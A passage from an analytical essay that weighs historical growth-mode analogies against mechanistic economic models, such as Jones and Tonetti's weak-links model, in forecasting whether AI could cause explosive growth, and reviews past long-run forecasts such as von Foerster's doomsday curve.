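The historical record helps somewhat in choosing between centuries and doublings as the unit. If transitions were equally likely in every century, the chance that both would fall in the last 10,000 of two million years is (1/200)², or 1 in 40,000. If they were equally likely in every doubling, the chance is (17/26)², or about 43 percent, because about 17 of the 26 doublings happened in those 10,000 years. The likelihood ratio is about 17,000 in favour of doublings.

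This is a good reason to reject the figure of 0.015 percent, but a weaker reason to accept 11 percent. The transitions themselves caused so many doublings in those years, and other ways of counting trials would pass the same test. For example, if a larger population makes a transition more likely, we should count years of human life. World population growth has slowed sharply since 1968, so future trials counted this way would accumulate more slowly than a count of doublings suggests.

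Davidson tried several ways of counting past years as trials. He considered the objection that people have always wanted to automate their work, so the search for AGI began around 5000 BCE. With every year counted equally and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 0.22 percent. He then weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as much as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rose to about 3 percent.

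Davidson also used past transformations directly. He assumed that there had been two and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress, and he concluded that the first-trial probability for AGI should be below 1 in 130 a year. A constant chance of 1 in 130 adds up to about 14 percent over 19 years, close to the 11 percent per doubling in the illustration. The two figures don't independently support each other, because both calculations count two events and give more weight to years with faster progress. Davidson called past transformations only a somewhat informative reference class, since there are very few of them and perhaps none had an impact comparable to AGI's.

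### Why the evidence is weaker than the count suggests

Two successes leave the true chance per doubling very uncertain. With Laplace's prior, there is a 90 percent probability that it is between 3 and 22 percent. The single figure of 11 percent is an average over that range.

The two cases may not be separate, either. Industry needed towns, specialised trades and a food surplus, all of which came from farming. If farming made industry nearly inevitable, we have seen one process with two stages, and it's unclear whether a third stage follows. Counting one transition instead of two lowers the chance for the next doubling to 7 percent, but that still treats the remaining case as a random draw.

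A further problem is that people chose the categories after seeing the data. Sevilla and Erdil advise forecasters who start a record at an event not to count that event, because the record was certain to contain it. We might apply this to the growth record by starting at farming, since the evidence on foragers is so poor, and not counting farming as a transition. That leaves one transition in about 17 doublings. Laplace's rule still gives about 11 percent, because we have also dropped nine doublings without a transition.

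Correcting for the search that found the transitions is harder. Anyone who looks through a noisy record for sudden changes will probably find some. Suppose, for illustration, that two jumps would appear in 80 percent of histories with real growth modes and in 60 percent of histories with continuous, noisy acceleration. Seeing two jumps would then favour real modes by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Christiano expected that histories simulated with Roodman's continuous model would look about as much like a sum of exponentials as the real record does. If he is right, the appearance of separate modes is weak evidence that they exist.

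The number of adjustable parameters matters for a similar reason. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Christiano pointed out that we can't judge a model of three exponentials by its best fit alone. A forecaster must spread the model's prior probability over all the values its parameters could take, so any particular version starts with only a small share.

For example, suppose a simple model gives the observed data a 10 percent probability. A flexible model has ten equally likely settings, one of which gives the data 50 percent and the other nine 1 percent each. Its average is 5.9 percent, so the evidence favours the simple model, even though the flexible model's best setting fits five times better. Hanson's three-mode model has eight adjustable parameters, and Roodman's has four, including the size of the random shocks.

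This penalty is a reason to doubt that a close fit supports separate modes, but not a conclusive one. Garfinkel thought historians' accounts and the large differences between farming and industrial economies should count for at least as much as simplicity. A forecaster can include such knowledge in the prior, but should then say how much of the final probability comes from it and how much from the growth data.

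### Transitions with random waiting times

In an online post, one forecaster used Hanson's figures to model how many doublings each growth mode lasts. The model treats that number as a random draw from an exponential distribution, so a mode's chance of ending in its next doubling is the same however long it has lasted. The forecaster estimated the rate from the two completed modes, foraging (8.9 doublings) and farming (about 7.5), while accounting for the roughly 10 doublings that industry had lasted so far.

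Adding the three numbers gives 26.4 doublings with two endings. Starting from a prior that favours no particular timescale, the chance that the industrial mode will survive another t doublings is:

(1 + t/26.4)^−2

Over two doublings, the chance of no transition is 86 percent, so the chance of a transition is 14 percent. The chance of a transition reaches one half after about 11 more doublings, or two centuries at the recent pace. The post put the probability that AI would be the cause at 65 percent if a transition happened within about a hundred years. If the same share applies to the next two doublings, the chance of an AI-driven transition in that period is about 9 percent.

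The choice of distribution affects the forecast as much as the data do. The post also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for some extremely long modes, and this lowers the chance for the next two doublings to about 5 percent. The forecaster preferred the exponential because the Pareto gives too much probability to modes of thousands of doublings, which may be physically impossible. That reason is sensible, but it comes from physics rather than from the two completed modes.

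The post then calculated how much other evidence it would take to reach even odds of a transition within two doublings. A 14 percent chance is odds of about 1 to 6, so that evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 6. In the post's assessment, AI progress up to then provided much weaker evidence than that. The assessment predates today's AI systems, but the calculation is still useful because it separates what history contributes from what AI progress has to contribute.

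Several readers questioned the model itself. One asked why anyone should prefer separate modes with random waiting times to a single accelerating curve, which predicts a transition around the middle of this century. Another thought the word "phase" suggested a common law behind events that might be barely related. A third pointed to estimates that British output grew by about 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, and by about 2 percent from then until the early twentieth century. At 0.6 percent, output doubles in little more than a century, far faster than in a typical farming economy. It is therefore unclear whether the transition had already happened by 1476, and a model of waiting times requires a date for the end of each wait.

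The forecaster conceded that this made the picture less clear and proposed a more careful version with five parameters. One proposal for testing it against a model of continuous acceleration was to fit both models to the data every hundred years and score their predictions for the next century. The forecaster wanted to score only their predictions of whether output would grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling had taken. That is closer to what people want to know about AI, but it has happened at most twice in history, so the test could hardly distinguish between the models.

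### Three grades of support

Instead of asking for an exact number, we can ask what kind of support an analogy gives. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha separates three grades:

- **Strong confirmation** raises the probability of the conclusion above some high threshold.
- **Incremental confirmation** makes the conclusion more probable than it was before.
- **Plausibility** gives the conclusion a high enough starting probability to take it seriously.

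How strongly a past case supports a forecast depends on how much we already know about a generalization that covers both, and strong support requires a well-tested one. In the nineteenth century, the engineer William Froude found that a model ship and a full-size ship behave alike when they have the same speed / √(length × gravity). The resistance from waves then rises with the cube of the length, so a ship ten times as long as its model meets 1,000 times the resistance. Engineers could therefore use cheap models to estimate how much power a ship would need.

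Research on mice can add some support to a claim about people. About 99 percent of human genes have a counterpart in mice, which is a general reason to expect similar diseases but not enough to trust a particular result. Spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling muscles, does not occur naturally in mice because the relevant genes differ. Researchers therefore gave mice a gene resembling the human one. These mice develop the disease, so a treatment's effect on them is better evidence about its effect on people.

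When the generalization behind an analogy is itself a guess, the analogy shows only that its conclusion is plausible. Potters in Peru mark their pots to tell them apart in a shared kiln. The archaeologist Christopher Donnan proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that similar marks on ancient Moche pots had the same purpose.

The growth analogy makes it plausible that AI could bring a faster mode of growth. It falls far short of strong confirmation because nobody has a tested law of transitions comparable to Froude's. Whether it reaches the middle grade depends on the ideas feedback loop. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions gives some evidence for the loop that is independent of the world growth curve, much as shared genes support research on mice. But we would also need to know that AI can do the work of the growing human population that once drove the loop, and so far it does so only for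 some tasks.

A forecaster can't avoid this work by writing the link into a model. Dardashti and colleagues tried not to assume that their laboratory systems and black holes obey common principles. They required only that the probability of this be above zero. Bartha objects that the structure of their model still guarantees a correlation between the two, as the set-up with the boxes does. Hanson's assumption that every transition comes from the same distributions likewise guarantees a correlation between past transitions and the next one.

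### A little weight on an extreme model

Roodman argues that even a little trust in the historical pattern should change our expectations a great deal. His model has a fat tail, with enough probability on extreme outcomes to make the average future output it predicts infinite. If we mix a conventional forecast with even a tiny weight on this model, the average for the mixture is infinite too.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion would be the same whether we gave the model a weight of 10 percent or one in a billion. The infinite average therefore doesn't help us decide how seriously to take the model, which is what we wanted to learn from history. It also depends on outcomes that physical limits rule out, as Roodman suggests when he reads the infinity as a sign of instability.

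If output has a limit, the weight we give to extreme growth matters again. Suppose we give a 99 percent chance to output doubling over some period and a 1 percent chance to it growing a thousandfold. The average outcome is almost a twelvefold increase, although the most likely outcome is still a doubling. If we cut the weight on the extreme case to one in a million, the average falls to just over a twofold increase.

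Roodman's argument therefore works for decisions that depend on the size of the outcome, such as how much to spend preparing for explosive growth. It changes the probability of such growth much less, because giving an extra model a weight of 1 percent can raise that probability by at most one percentage point.

### "Maybe, maybe not"

Christiano draws a weaker conclusion from history. He thinks it supports a significant chance of acceleration in each doubling of output, but his summary of whether it points to a takeoff soon was "maybe, maybe not". He still considers this an important change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and it leads him to look at what is happening in AI itself.

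The calculations above mostly support him. With two doublings still to come, the priors and waiting-time models put the chance of a transition between 5 and 20 percent. Someone who had put it at 1 percent because growth has been steady for a century would need a likelihood ratio between 5 and 25 to move to that range. That is a large change, but all of these estimates are still well below 50 percent.

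"Maybe, maybe not" is too vague for some decisions, however, since it could describe a chance of 5 percent or 50. In the bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's, for example, MacAskill's side needs at least a 20 percent chance of winning to break even. At 11 percent per doubling, the chance of a transition beginning between August 2026 and the end of 2033 is about 4 percent, and some transitions would begin too late or too gradually to win the bet. A forecaster who starts from 4 percent needs evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of about 6 or more to justify taking MacAskill's side.

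## What does the analogy add to a model of how AI would raise growth?

A forecaster can predict an AI takeoff without mentioning farming or industry, because standard growth models imply faster growth if AI could do every job and output could buy more AI. Hanson's argument about factories that make their own workers has this form, and it gives a doubling time of about a month without a fitted curve. Past transitions seem to add little for anyone who accepts that argument, and doubt that AI can replace labour so fully is a reason to reject both the argument and the analogy.

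### Needing the answer in advance

This is the extrapolator's circle again. Checking whether the source is a good guide to the target may take so much knowledge of the target that we no longer need the source. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, discusses this problem for economists who measure a policy's effect in one place and want to predict it in another.

Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets have cut malaria infections in one country, and a second country's government is considering handing them out. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people might fish with them instead. Before relying on the first country's result, we would want to know whether people in the second will hang the nets and whether the nets will then protect them. If we knew that both were true, we could predict that infections would fall without using the first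 country's result.

Two places can differ in three ways. They may have different amounts of a factor that matters, such as good teachers, who make small classes more effective. That factor may also have a larger effect in one place than in the other. Or the causes may be connected differently. For example, extra lessons might help pupils in one country but embarrass them in another. Economists can adjust for the first difference, but their methods assume that the other two are absent.

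Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that it takes weaker assumptions to infer that a policy will have some effect than to infer how large the effect will be. Similarly, the claim that AI could speed up growth needs much less support than Hanson's claim that the speed-up will resemble a factor of 145 or 250.

### Checking only the last stage

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed comparative process tracing as a way out of the circle. As Khosrowi describes it, researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source. They then compare source and target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ, especially at a late step through which any effect has to pass.

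Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers knew how animals' bodies process the poison. If exposure also changes the last stage before cancer in people, then the earlier stages must either be similar or differ in ways that don't matter, so researchers don't have to trace every step. Even in this case, critics have questioned whether the method escapes the circle.

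Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin researchers were explaining something that had already happened. People had eaten the poison and developed cancer, so there were data on both. A country that has never had bed nets has no data on how nets affect infections, because no one there has one. Its government could hand some out and see what happens, but that would answer the question directly.

Predicting an AI takeoff is of this harder kind. In the last step of the ideas feedback loop, output buys workers who can do every kind of job. That step hasn't happened yet, so we can't use economic statistics to measure how strong it is.

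Forecasters can still test parts of the loop. Khosrowi suggests trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or asking residents what they would do with a net. Similarly, researchers can measure how well AI does research tasks and what it costs to run, or ask managers how they would reorganise their firms around it. Such tests are more useful for predicting whether AI will have an effect than for predicting its size, since a manager can't predict a growth rate, just as a villager can't predict a country's infection rate.

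Steel's method is more promising for explaining changes already under way. American productivity growth has recently picked up, and AI is the suspected cause. Both can be observed, and the spread of computers in the 1990s suggests which industries and kinds of investment to examine. But the method works only after growth has sped up, which is too late for forecasting.

### An economy of weak links

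A mechanistic forecast starts from a model of what would cause the outcome. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) contains the most detailed recent one based on measurements of past automation, though they mark the March version as preliminary.

In the model, production is divided into tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and every task is essential. Conversable Economist traces this idea to a 1993 theory by Kremer, from the same year as his population model. Kremer was thinking partly of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because of a faulty rubber seal.

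How tightly a weak link holds back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with unlimited output of every task but one. Suppose AI does a group of tasks perfectly and at no cost, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all spending. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

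(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of the American economy. Under these assumptions, automating all cognitive work would raise output by about 18 percent. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple output, and with σ at 1, the increase would have no limit.

Their evidence for a low σ includes the income that computers earn for their owners. Computing power has grown enormously, but its price has fallen even faster. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown.

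### How much past growth came from automation?

Before looking ahead, Jones and Tonetti estimate what automation did for American private business from 1950 to 2023. They split the growth of productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead over people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any improvement that helps all tasks equally. The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The paper's figures give growth of −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6), or about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all the growth therefore came from machines improving, and hardly any from people getting better at unaided work. The paper gives the example that a graduate today is probably not much better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

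Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines had improved as before, the tasks already automated would have become so cheap that they hardly mattered, and the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, instead puts automation's share of past growth at about half. The estimate depends on the version of the paper and on how much of a machine's later improvement counts as automation.

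It also depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. In its estimates, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually advanced at half that pace, the minimum estimate of machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the evidence that automation drove growth disappears.

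### Two futures, both slower than one might expect

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Better ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model once with machines improving as they did across private business, and once with all machines improving as those in the computer industry did.

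| | AI continues the past | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If a few tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

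On the slower path, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at its present rate. In an earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the figure was 19 percent for total output. On the faster path, growth reaches 13 percent in slides that Jones presented in May, compared with just under 10 percent in March. One critic dates the 13 percent growth to 2040.

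The distance between the two paths also hides how close the slower one is to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ (phi). If Φ is below 1 and the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth in income per person settles at:

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

On the slower path Φ is 0.95, so with population growing 1 percent a year, growth eventually reaches 19 percent. If Φ were 0.90, it would be 9 percent. Above 1, it explodes. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula for Φ:

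Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5 percent is their guess at how fast people improve, and 3 percent is the present growth rate of output. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and σ at 0.3, Φ comes to about 0.98. Changing σ alone to 0.5, a value consistent with several studies, raises Φ to 1.3. The "business as usual" forecast is therefore slow for the next few decades, but its long-run behaviour depends on σ, which nobody has measured precisely.

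### Critics who expect faster automation

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after Jones gave a talk on the model, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mostly about robots. They think people will still do some tasks for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The remaining weak links would be things like energy. In this model, σ limits growth by making slowly improving human labour scarce, so its value would hardly matter once AI could do those tasks better.

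That would follow if the robots arrived by the expected date. The evidence for that date is weaker. It consists of a trend in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, which Bayesian Investor extends to physical work, and a few promising results on robot dexterity. The post makes a stronger point about the industry data in the model, which end between 2017 and 2023 and so mostly miss any effect of today's AI systems on the pace of automation.

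Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same factor, while in practice companies would aim their research at the tasks that limit output most. It doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment while the human population barely changes. And AI might make research more productive, so that parameters fitted to the past would be wrong. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building them into a model.

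### Starting from full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI can do nearly everything people do, the chance of explosive growth this century is about even. They consider any estimate below 20 percent for that scenario unreasonably low.

They argue that even partial automation could produce a burst of very fast growth. If AI can cheaply do 90 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold because people and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining 10 percent. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise because it keeps everyone in their original tasks, although Jones and Tonetti's simulations do allow workers to move.

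Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. One is that electricity and computers did not change the growth rate. They accept this as a good reason to doubt that most new technologies, including fusion power, would cause explosive growth. But they don't think it rules out a technology that could replace labour, the main input that investment can't increase. They take slow automation and shortages of energy, land or equipment more seriously. They also warn that the objections may be right or wrong together. If extra intelligence turns out to be less useful than expected, several obstacles could become harder to overcome at once.

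*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that achieving a century of technical progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. Effort has to grow this much because researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas become harder to find. In the paper's conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year. That is a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

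Weak links would change this result drastically. Suppose, for illustration, that thinking makes up half the cost of research and experiments the other half, with σ at 0.3. Even infinite thinking would then raise research output to only 1.35 times its old level, or 2.7 times if all the freed researchers could run experiments instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but argues that a century's worth could still happen in a decade. Whether that's right depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, and on how quickly AI can help build more laboratories.

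Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider the physical side in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. At first, AI would tell human workers how to do their jobs better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and begin building more robots.

One way to estimate how fast robots could multiply is to look at American factories, which each year produce about half the value of their own buildings and machines. At that rate, the factories could reproduce themselves in two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one. A second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot costing $100,000 that works around the clock might do $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen this to a year or two, and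 cheaper AI labour would shorten it again.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the robots to multiply faster as they become cheaper to make. Across the economy, cumulative research has had to double about three times to halve costs. If robots follow the same pattern and their number first doubles in a year, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before, and ten doublings take a little over four years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a lower limit of days or weeks per doubling, based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed. This is close to Hanson's two weeks, but animal breeding rates are not evidence about the transition to farming.

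### Where the forecasts part

These forecasters mostly agree on the theory, and their papers don't contradict each other. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes once machines can do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth as likely as not, but only if AI can do nearly all tasks.

Estimates differ on how soon machines will take over the last tasks that people do. If firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the share of tasks done by people would take almost 80 years to fall from 19 percent, its level in 2023, to 5 percent. The model allows this rate to rise, but only slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu think that going from the first noticeable effects on the economy to full automation would take at most 30 to 40 years, because the computing power available to AI grows so fast.

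They also disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu consider values below about a third implausible, and Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below that. The studies both papers cite measure how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that these studies overstate σ because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

The disagreement about timing turns out to matter more. Take the case where AI does 90 percent of tasks, but use Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. Output still rises 27-fold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 39 percent a year, which Davidson's 2021 report would count as explosive. Spread over 40 years, it is less than 9 percent. (Both figures assume practically unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most 100 million AI workers.)

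### The past inside the models

None of these models avoids history. Each needs numbers, and most of them come from the past.

| Forecast | Taken from the past | What has to hold for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slower path | Automation in American business, 1950–2023 | AI takes over tasks much as earlier machines did |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster path | The computer industry, 1987–2017 | Every industry can improve as that one did |
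| Erdil and Besiroglu | Returns to research in the United States | Ideas get harder to find at the same rate when AI looks for them |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Research effort and technical progress, 1930–2015 | The same, with experiments keeping up |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Falling costs in chemicals, energy and other industries | Robots become cheaper in a similar way, and no essential part runs short |

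Every row is an argument by analogy. Even the path that Jones and Tonetti call a break with the past is based on a comparison with computer manufacturing. The analogies now compare single parameters instead of whole transitions. This is an improvement because people can test a claim about the cost of robots much sooner than a claim about the next growth mode.

But a smaller version of the circle returns, because we would have to watch AI do research for some time to know whether ideas will get harder to find at the old rate when AI does the research. Khosrowi's three levels help to sort the objections. Adjusting the model for a larger research workforce deals only with amounts. Coey's doubt about research productivity is that the same cause may have a different strength, and the missing digital workers are a difference in how the causes connect. No amount of extra data from 1950 to 2023 would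 settle the last two objections.

Older history sometimes provides a base rate. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has become roughly 30 times faster since the farming era and that one major bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this they estimate a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. Their calculation leaves out the known bottleneck, and including it in Sevilla and Erdil's formula would give 64 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a much lower figure after looking at particular resources. Energy use, for example, could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the earth.

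### History as a test of the theory

Some defenders of explosive growth use the past to choose between theories of growth, not to claim that AI resembles farming. They argue that one theory explains the past better than its rivals, and that this theory implies explosive growth when we add AI that can replace labour.

This argument is better than direct analogy in one respect. A theory of tides tested on the Atlantic can be applied to the Pacific without a list of the ways the two oceans are alike. A growth theory tested in the same way would be, in Bartha's terms, the well-tested generalization that the growth-mode argument lacks.

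Erdil and Besiroglu list three successes for their theory, in which growth depends on people having ideas that become harder to find. Growth should accelerate while technology limits population, as Kremer argued it did. It should stop accelerating when population growth slows, as it did in the twentieth century. The fastest sustained growth should be of the same order as the fastest population growth, about 3 percent a year, as it has been.

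The first success depends on population figures that Garfinkel found too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a single break. The second is sounder, but economists already knew growth had been steady before they developed this kind of theory, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Rival explanations, such as better institutions, might fit the same broad facts. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that these rivals deserve some weight, and that AI is well outside the conditions in which the theory has been tested.

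Even if the analogy succeeded completely, it would not settle the main disagreement. Jones and Tonetti, like Erdil and Besiroglu, assume that growth comes from ideas that become harder to find, and both pairs take their parameters for this from the same American research. Evidence for the theory from the year 1000 or 1800 therefore supports both forecasts, but it doesn't help predict when a robot will be able to rewire a house.

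### Looking for signs of an acceleration

We could watch for signs that a growth explosion is near instead of predicting its date. Nordhaus (2017) proposed several tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and concluded from American data that an explosion was not close.

The tests, like the weak-link model, concern whether information can easily replace everything else. Computing costs fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, but computation can't replace food. If falling prices led people to spend a growing share of their money on the fastest-improving goods, those goods would come to dominate the economy and raise its growth rate. If that share fell, slowly improving goods would dominate instead.

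Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for 89 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest generally took a shrinking share of spending, which is evidence against an approaching acceleration in growth. But this test could not have revealed a true explosion, because on Nordhaus's analysis unbounded growth can come only from the production side, if firms can replace labour and materials with information.

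Jones and Tonetti provide newer evidence on that side. The income share of computers has fallen, which is consistent with Nordhaus's conclusion, but capital's total share of income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. Their model would produce a rising capital share if machines were on the way to doing everything, though the rise could have other causes. Both trends mostly predate companies' use of today's AI, so they are better evidence about computers than about AI.

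Ordinary growth figures would also be less reassuring than they seem, because growth could remain ordinary until shortly before an explosion. On Jones and Tonetti's slower path, a future in which growth explodes looks the same for 75 years as one in which it dies away. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that when a constant share of tasks is automated each year, most of the growth comes at the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. A rapid fall in the number of tasks that firms still need people to do would be a more useful early sign.

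### What only one of the methods can do

A model can describe an economy that has never existed. No past society had machines that did all its cognitive work and none of its manual work, so there is no case to compare with AI at that stage. Jones and Tonetti can still calculate what such machines would do to output, and a critic can dispute each number in the calculation separately.

Models are also better than the analogy for asking who would gain. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital reproduce itself, and finds that this typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital ends up with all the income if machines can do every task. If even 3 percent of tasks always need people, labour eventually gets nearly all of it, because the human tasks are the only scarce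 ones left. No one could have inferred from world growth rates since 1000 BCE that such a small difference might matter so much to who gets the income.

History can show what a model leaves out. In Allen's disputed account of the Industrial Revolution, British inventors worked on machines that saved expensive labour. Coey finds this kind of targeted research missing from the weak-link model. History also offers partial comparisons for single steps in a forecast. In discussing whether governments could hold AI back, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but smugglers got the workers, machines and plans out anyway.

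Above all, the historical record shows that a growth model's parameters can change. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, an economist in England in 1600 who fitted a model to the previous three centuries would have estimated zero productivity growth and forecast that it would continue. Nothing in the data would have shown that the forecast was wrong. Any forecast fitted to American data since 1950 should therefore leave room for a wider range of outcomes, including slower growth than the model allows.

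## How well have forecasts from history and from mechanisms performed?

Both kinds of forecast have a patchy track record. Long-run curves have the longest record, and the most famous of them reached its end date in November 2026.

### The population curve that reached infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

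N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is population and τ (tau) is the number of years left until late 2026. As τ falls to zero, N goes to infinity. The formula missed the 24 estimates by only about 7 percent on average. The fitted end date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

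The world had about 8.3 billion people on the predicted date, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a figure of 8.2 billion for July.

The curve did well for longer than this ending suggests. It was somewhat too low at first. A 1975 follow-up article in *Science* discussed whether doomsday was "on target", and another in 1987 described population as "still ahead of schedule". TechSpot dates the end of the close fit to the late 1970s, while a historian quoted by Gibbs puts it around 1993. We can see why they disagree by comparing both the population and the growth rate that the formula implies with modern United Nations estimates.

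| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion | 6% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% | 1.0% |

In 1994 the formula gave almost exactly the right population but twice the actual growth rate. The real population had been above the formula's curve, but its growth had slowed since the late 1960s, and the curve happened to cross it that year. Anyone checking only the total would have thought the model was doing better than ever, even though the growth rate had been a sign of trouble for about two decades.

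Von Foerster and colleagues defended their extrapolation by calculating that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 they had to extend the data by only 4 percent, measured in years, but this meant extending a record of about four population doublings to infinitely many.

Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the curve but a little unfair to von Foerster, whose paper calls for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady and calculates that families would have to shrink to just over two children. World fertility has since fallen from about five births per woman to a little over two, without central control. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday"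 equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the date and expected some such limit on growth. The forecast was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had before, which it did not.

Demographers who modelled births and deaths did better over the long run than von Foerster's formula, which didn't allow for falling birth rates. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.3 billion people for 2000. The actual number was about 6.2 billion, while von Foerster's formula gives 7.0 billion. The demographers' short-run forecasts were not especially good, since TechSpot reports that conventional forecasts were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

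The same slowdown undermines Kremer's regression, in which each extra billion people went with 0.52 percentage points more population growth. Extended to today's population, that line gives growth of about 4.3 percent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 percent. Kremer's fuller model allows for such a slowdown. The simple curve is still easy to refit. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data up to 2023 and finds a hyperbola from about 1700 that goes to infinity in 2030. The lesson from 1994 is to check the growth rate before taking such a date seriously.

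Actual growth has also fallen further behind the plain version of Roodman's curve since 2019. A date of 2047 would require growth of almost 9 percent a year now, but the United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts 2.5 percent for 2026.

### Hanson's curve since 2000

Hanson knew about von Foerster's curve and called such hyperbolas infamous warnings against taking a model too literally. His own model never reaches infinity, and 25 years of new data are now available to test it.

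With the published parameters, the weight on industry's growth rate in the CES fit rises from 45 percent in 2000 to 51 percent in 2025. This implies that annual growth should have risen from 5.1 to 5.8 percent and world product should have grown 3.8-fold. World product actually grew about 2.4-fold based on the International Monetary Fund's annual growth rates, which weight countries by purchasing power, and roughly doubled at market exchange rates.

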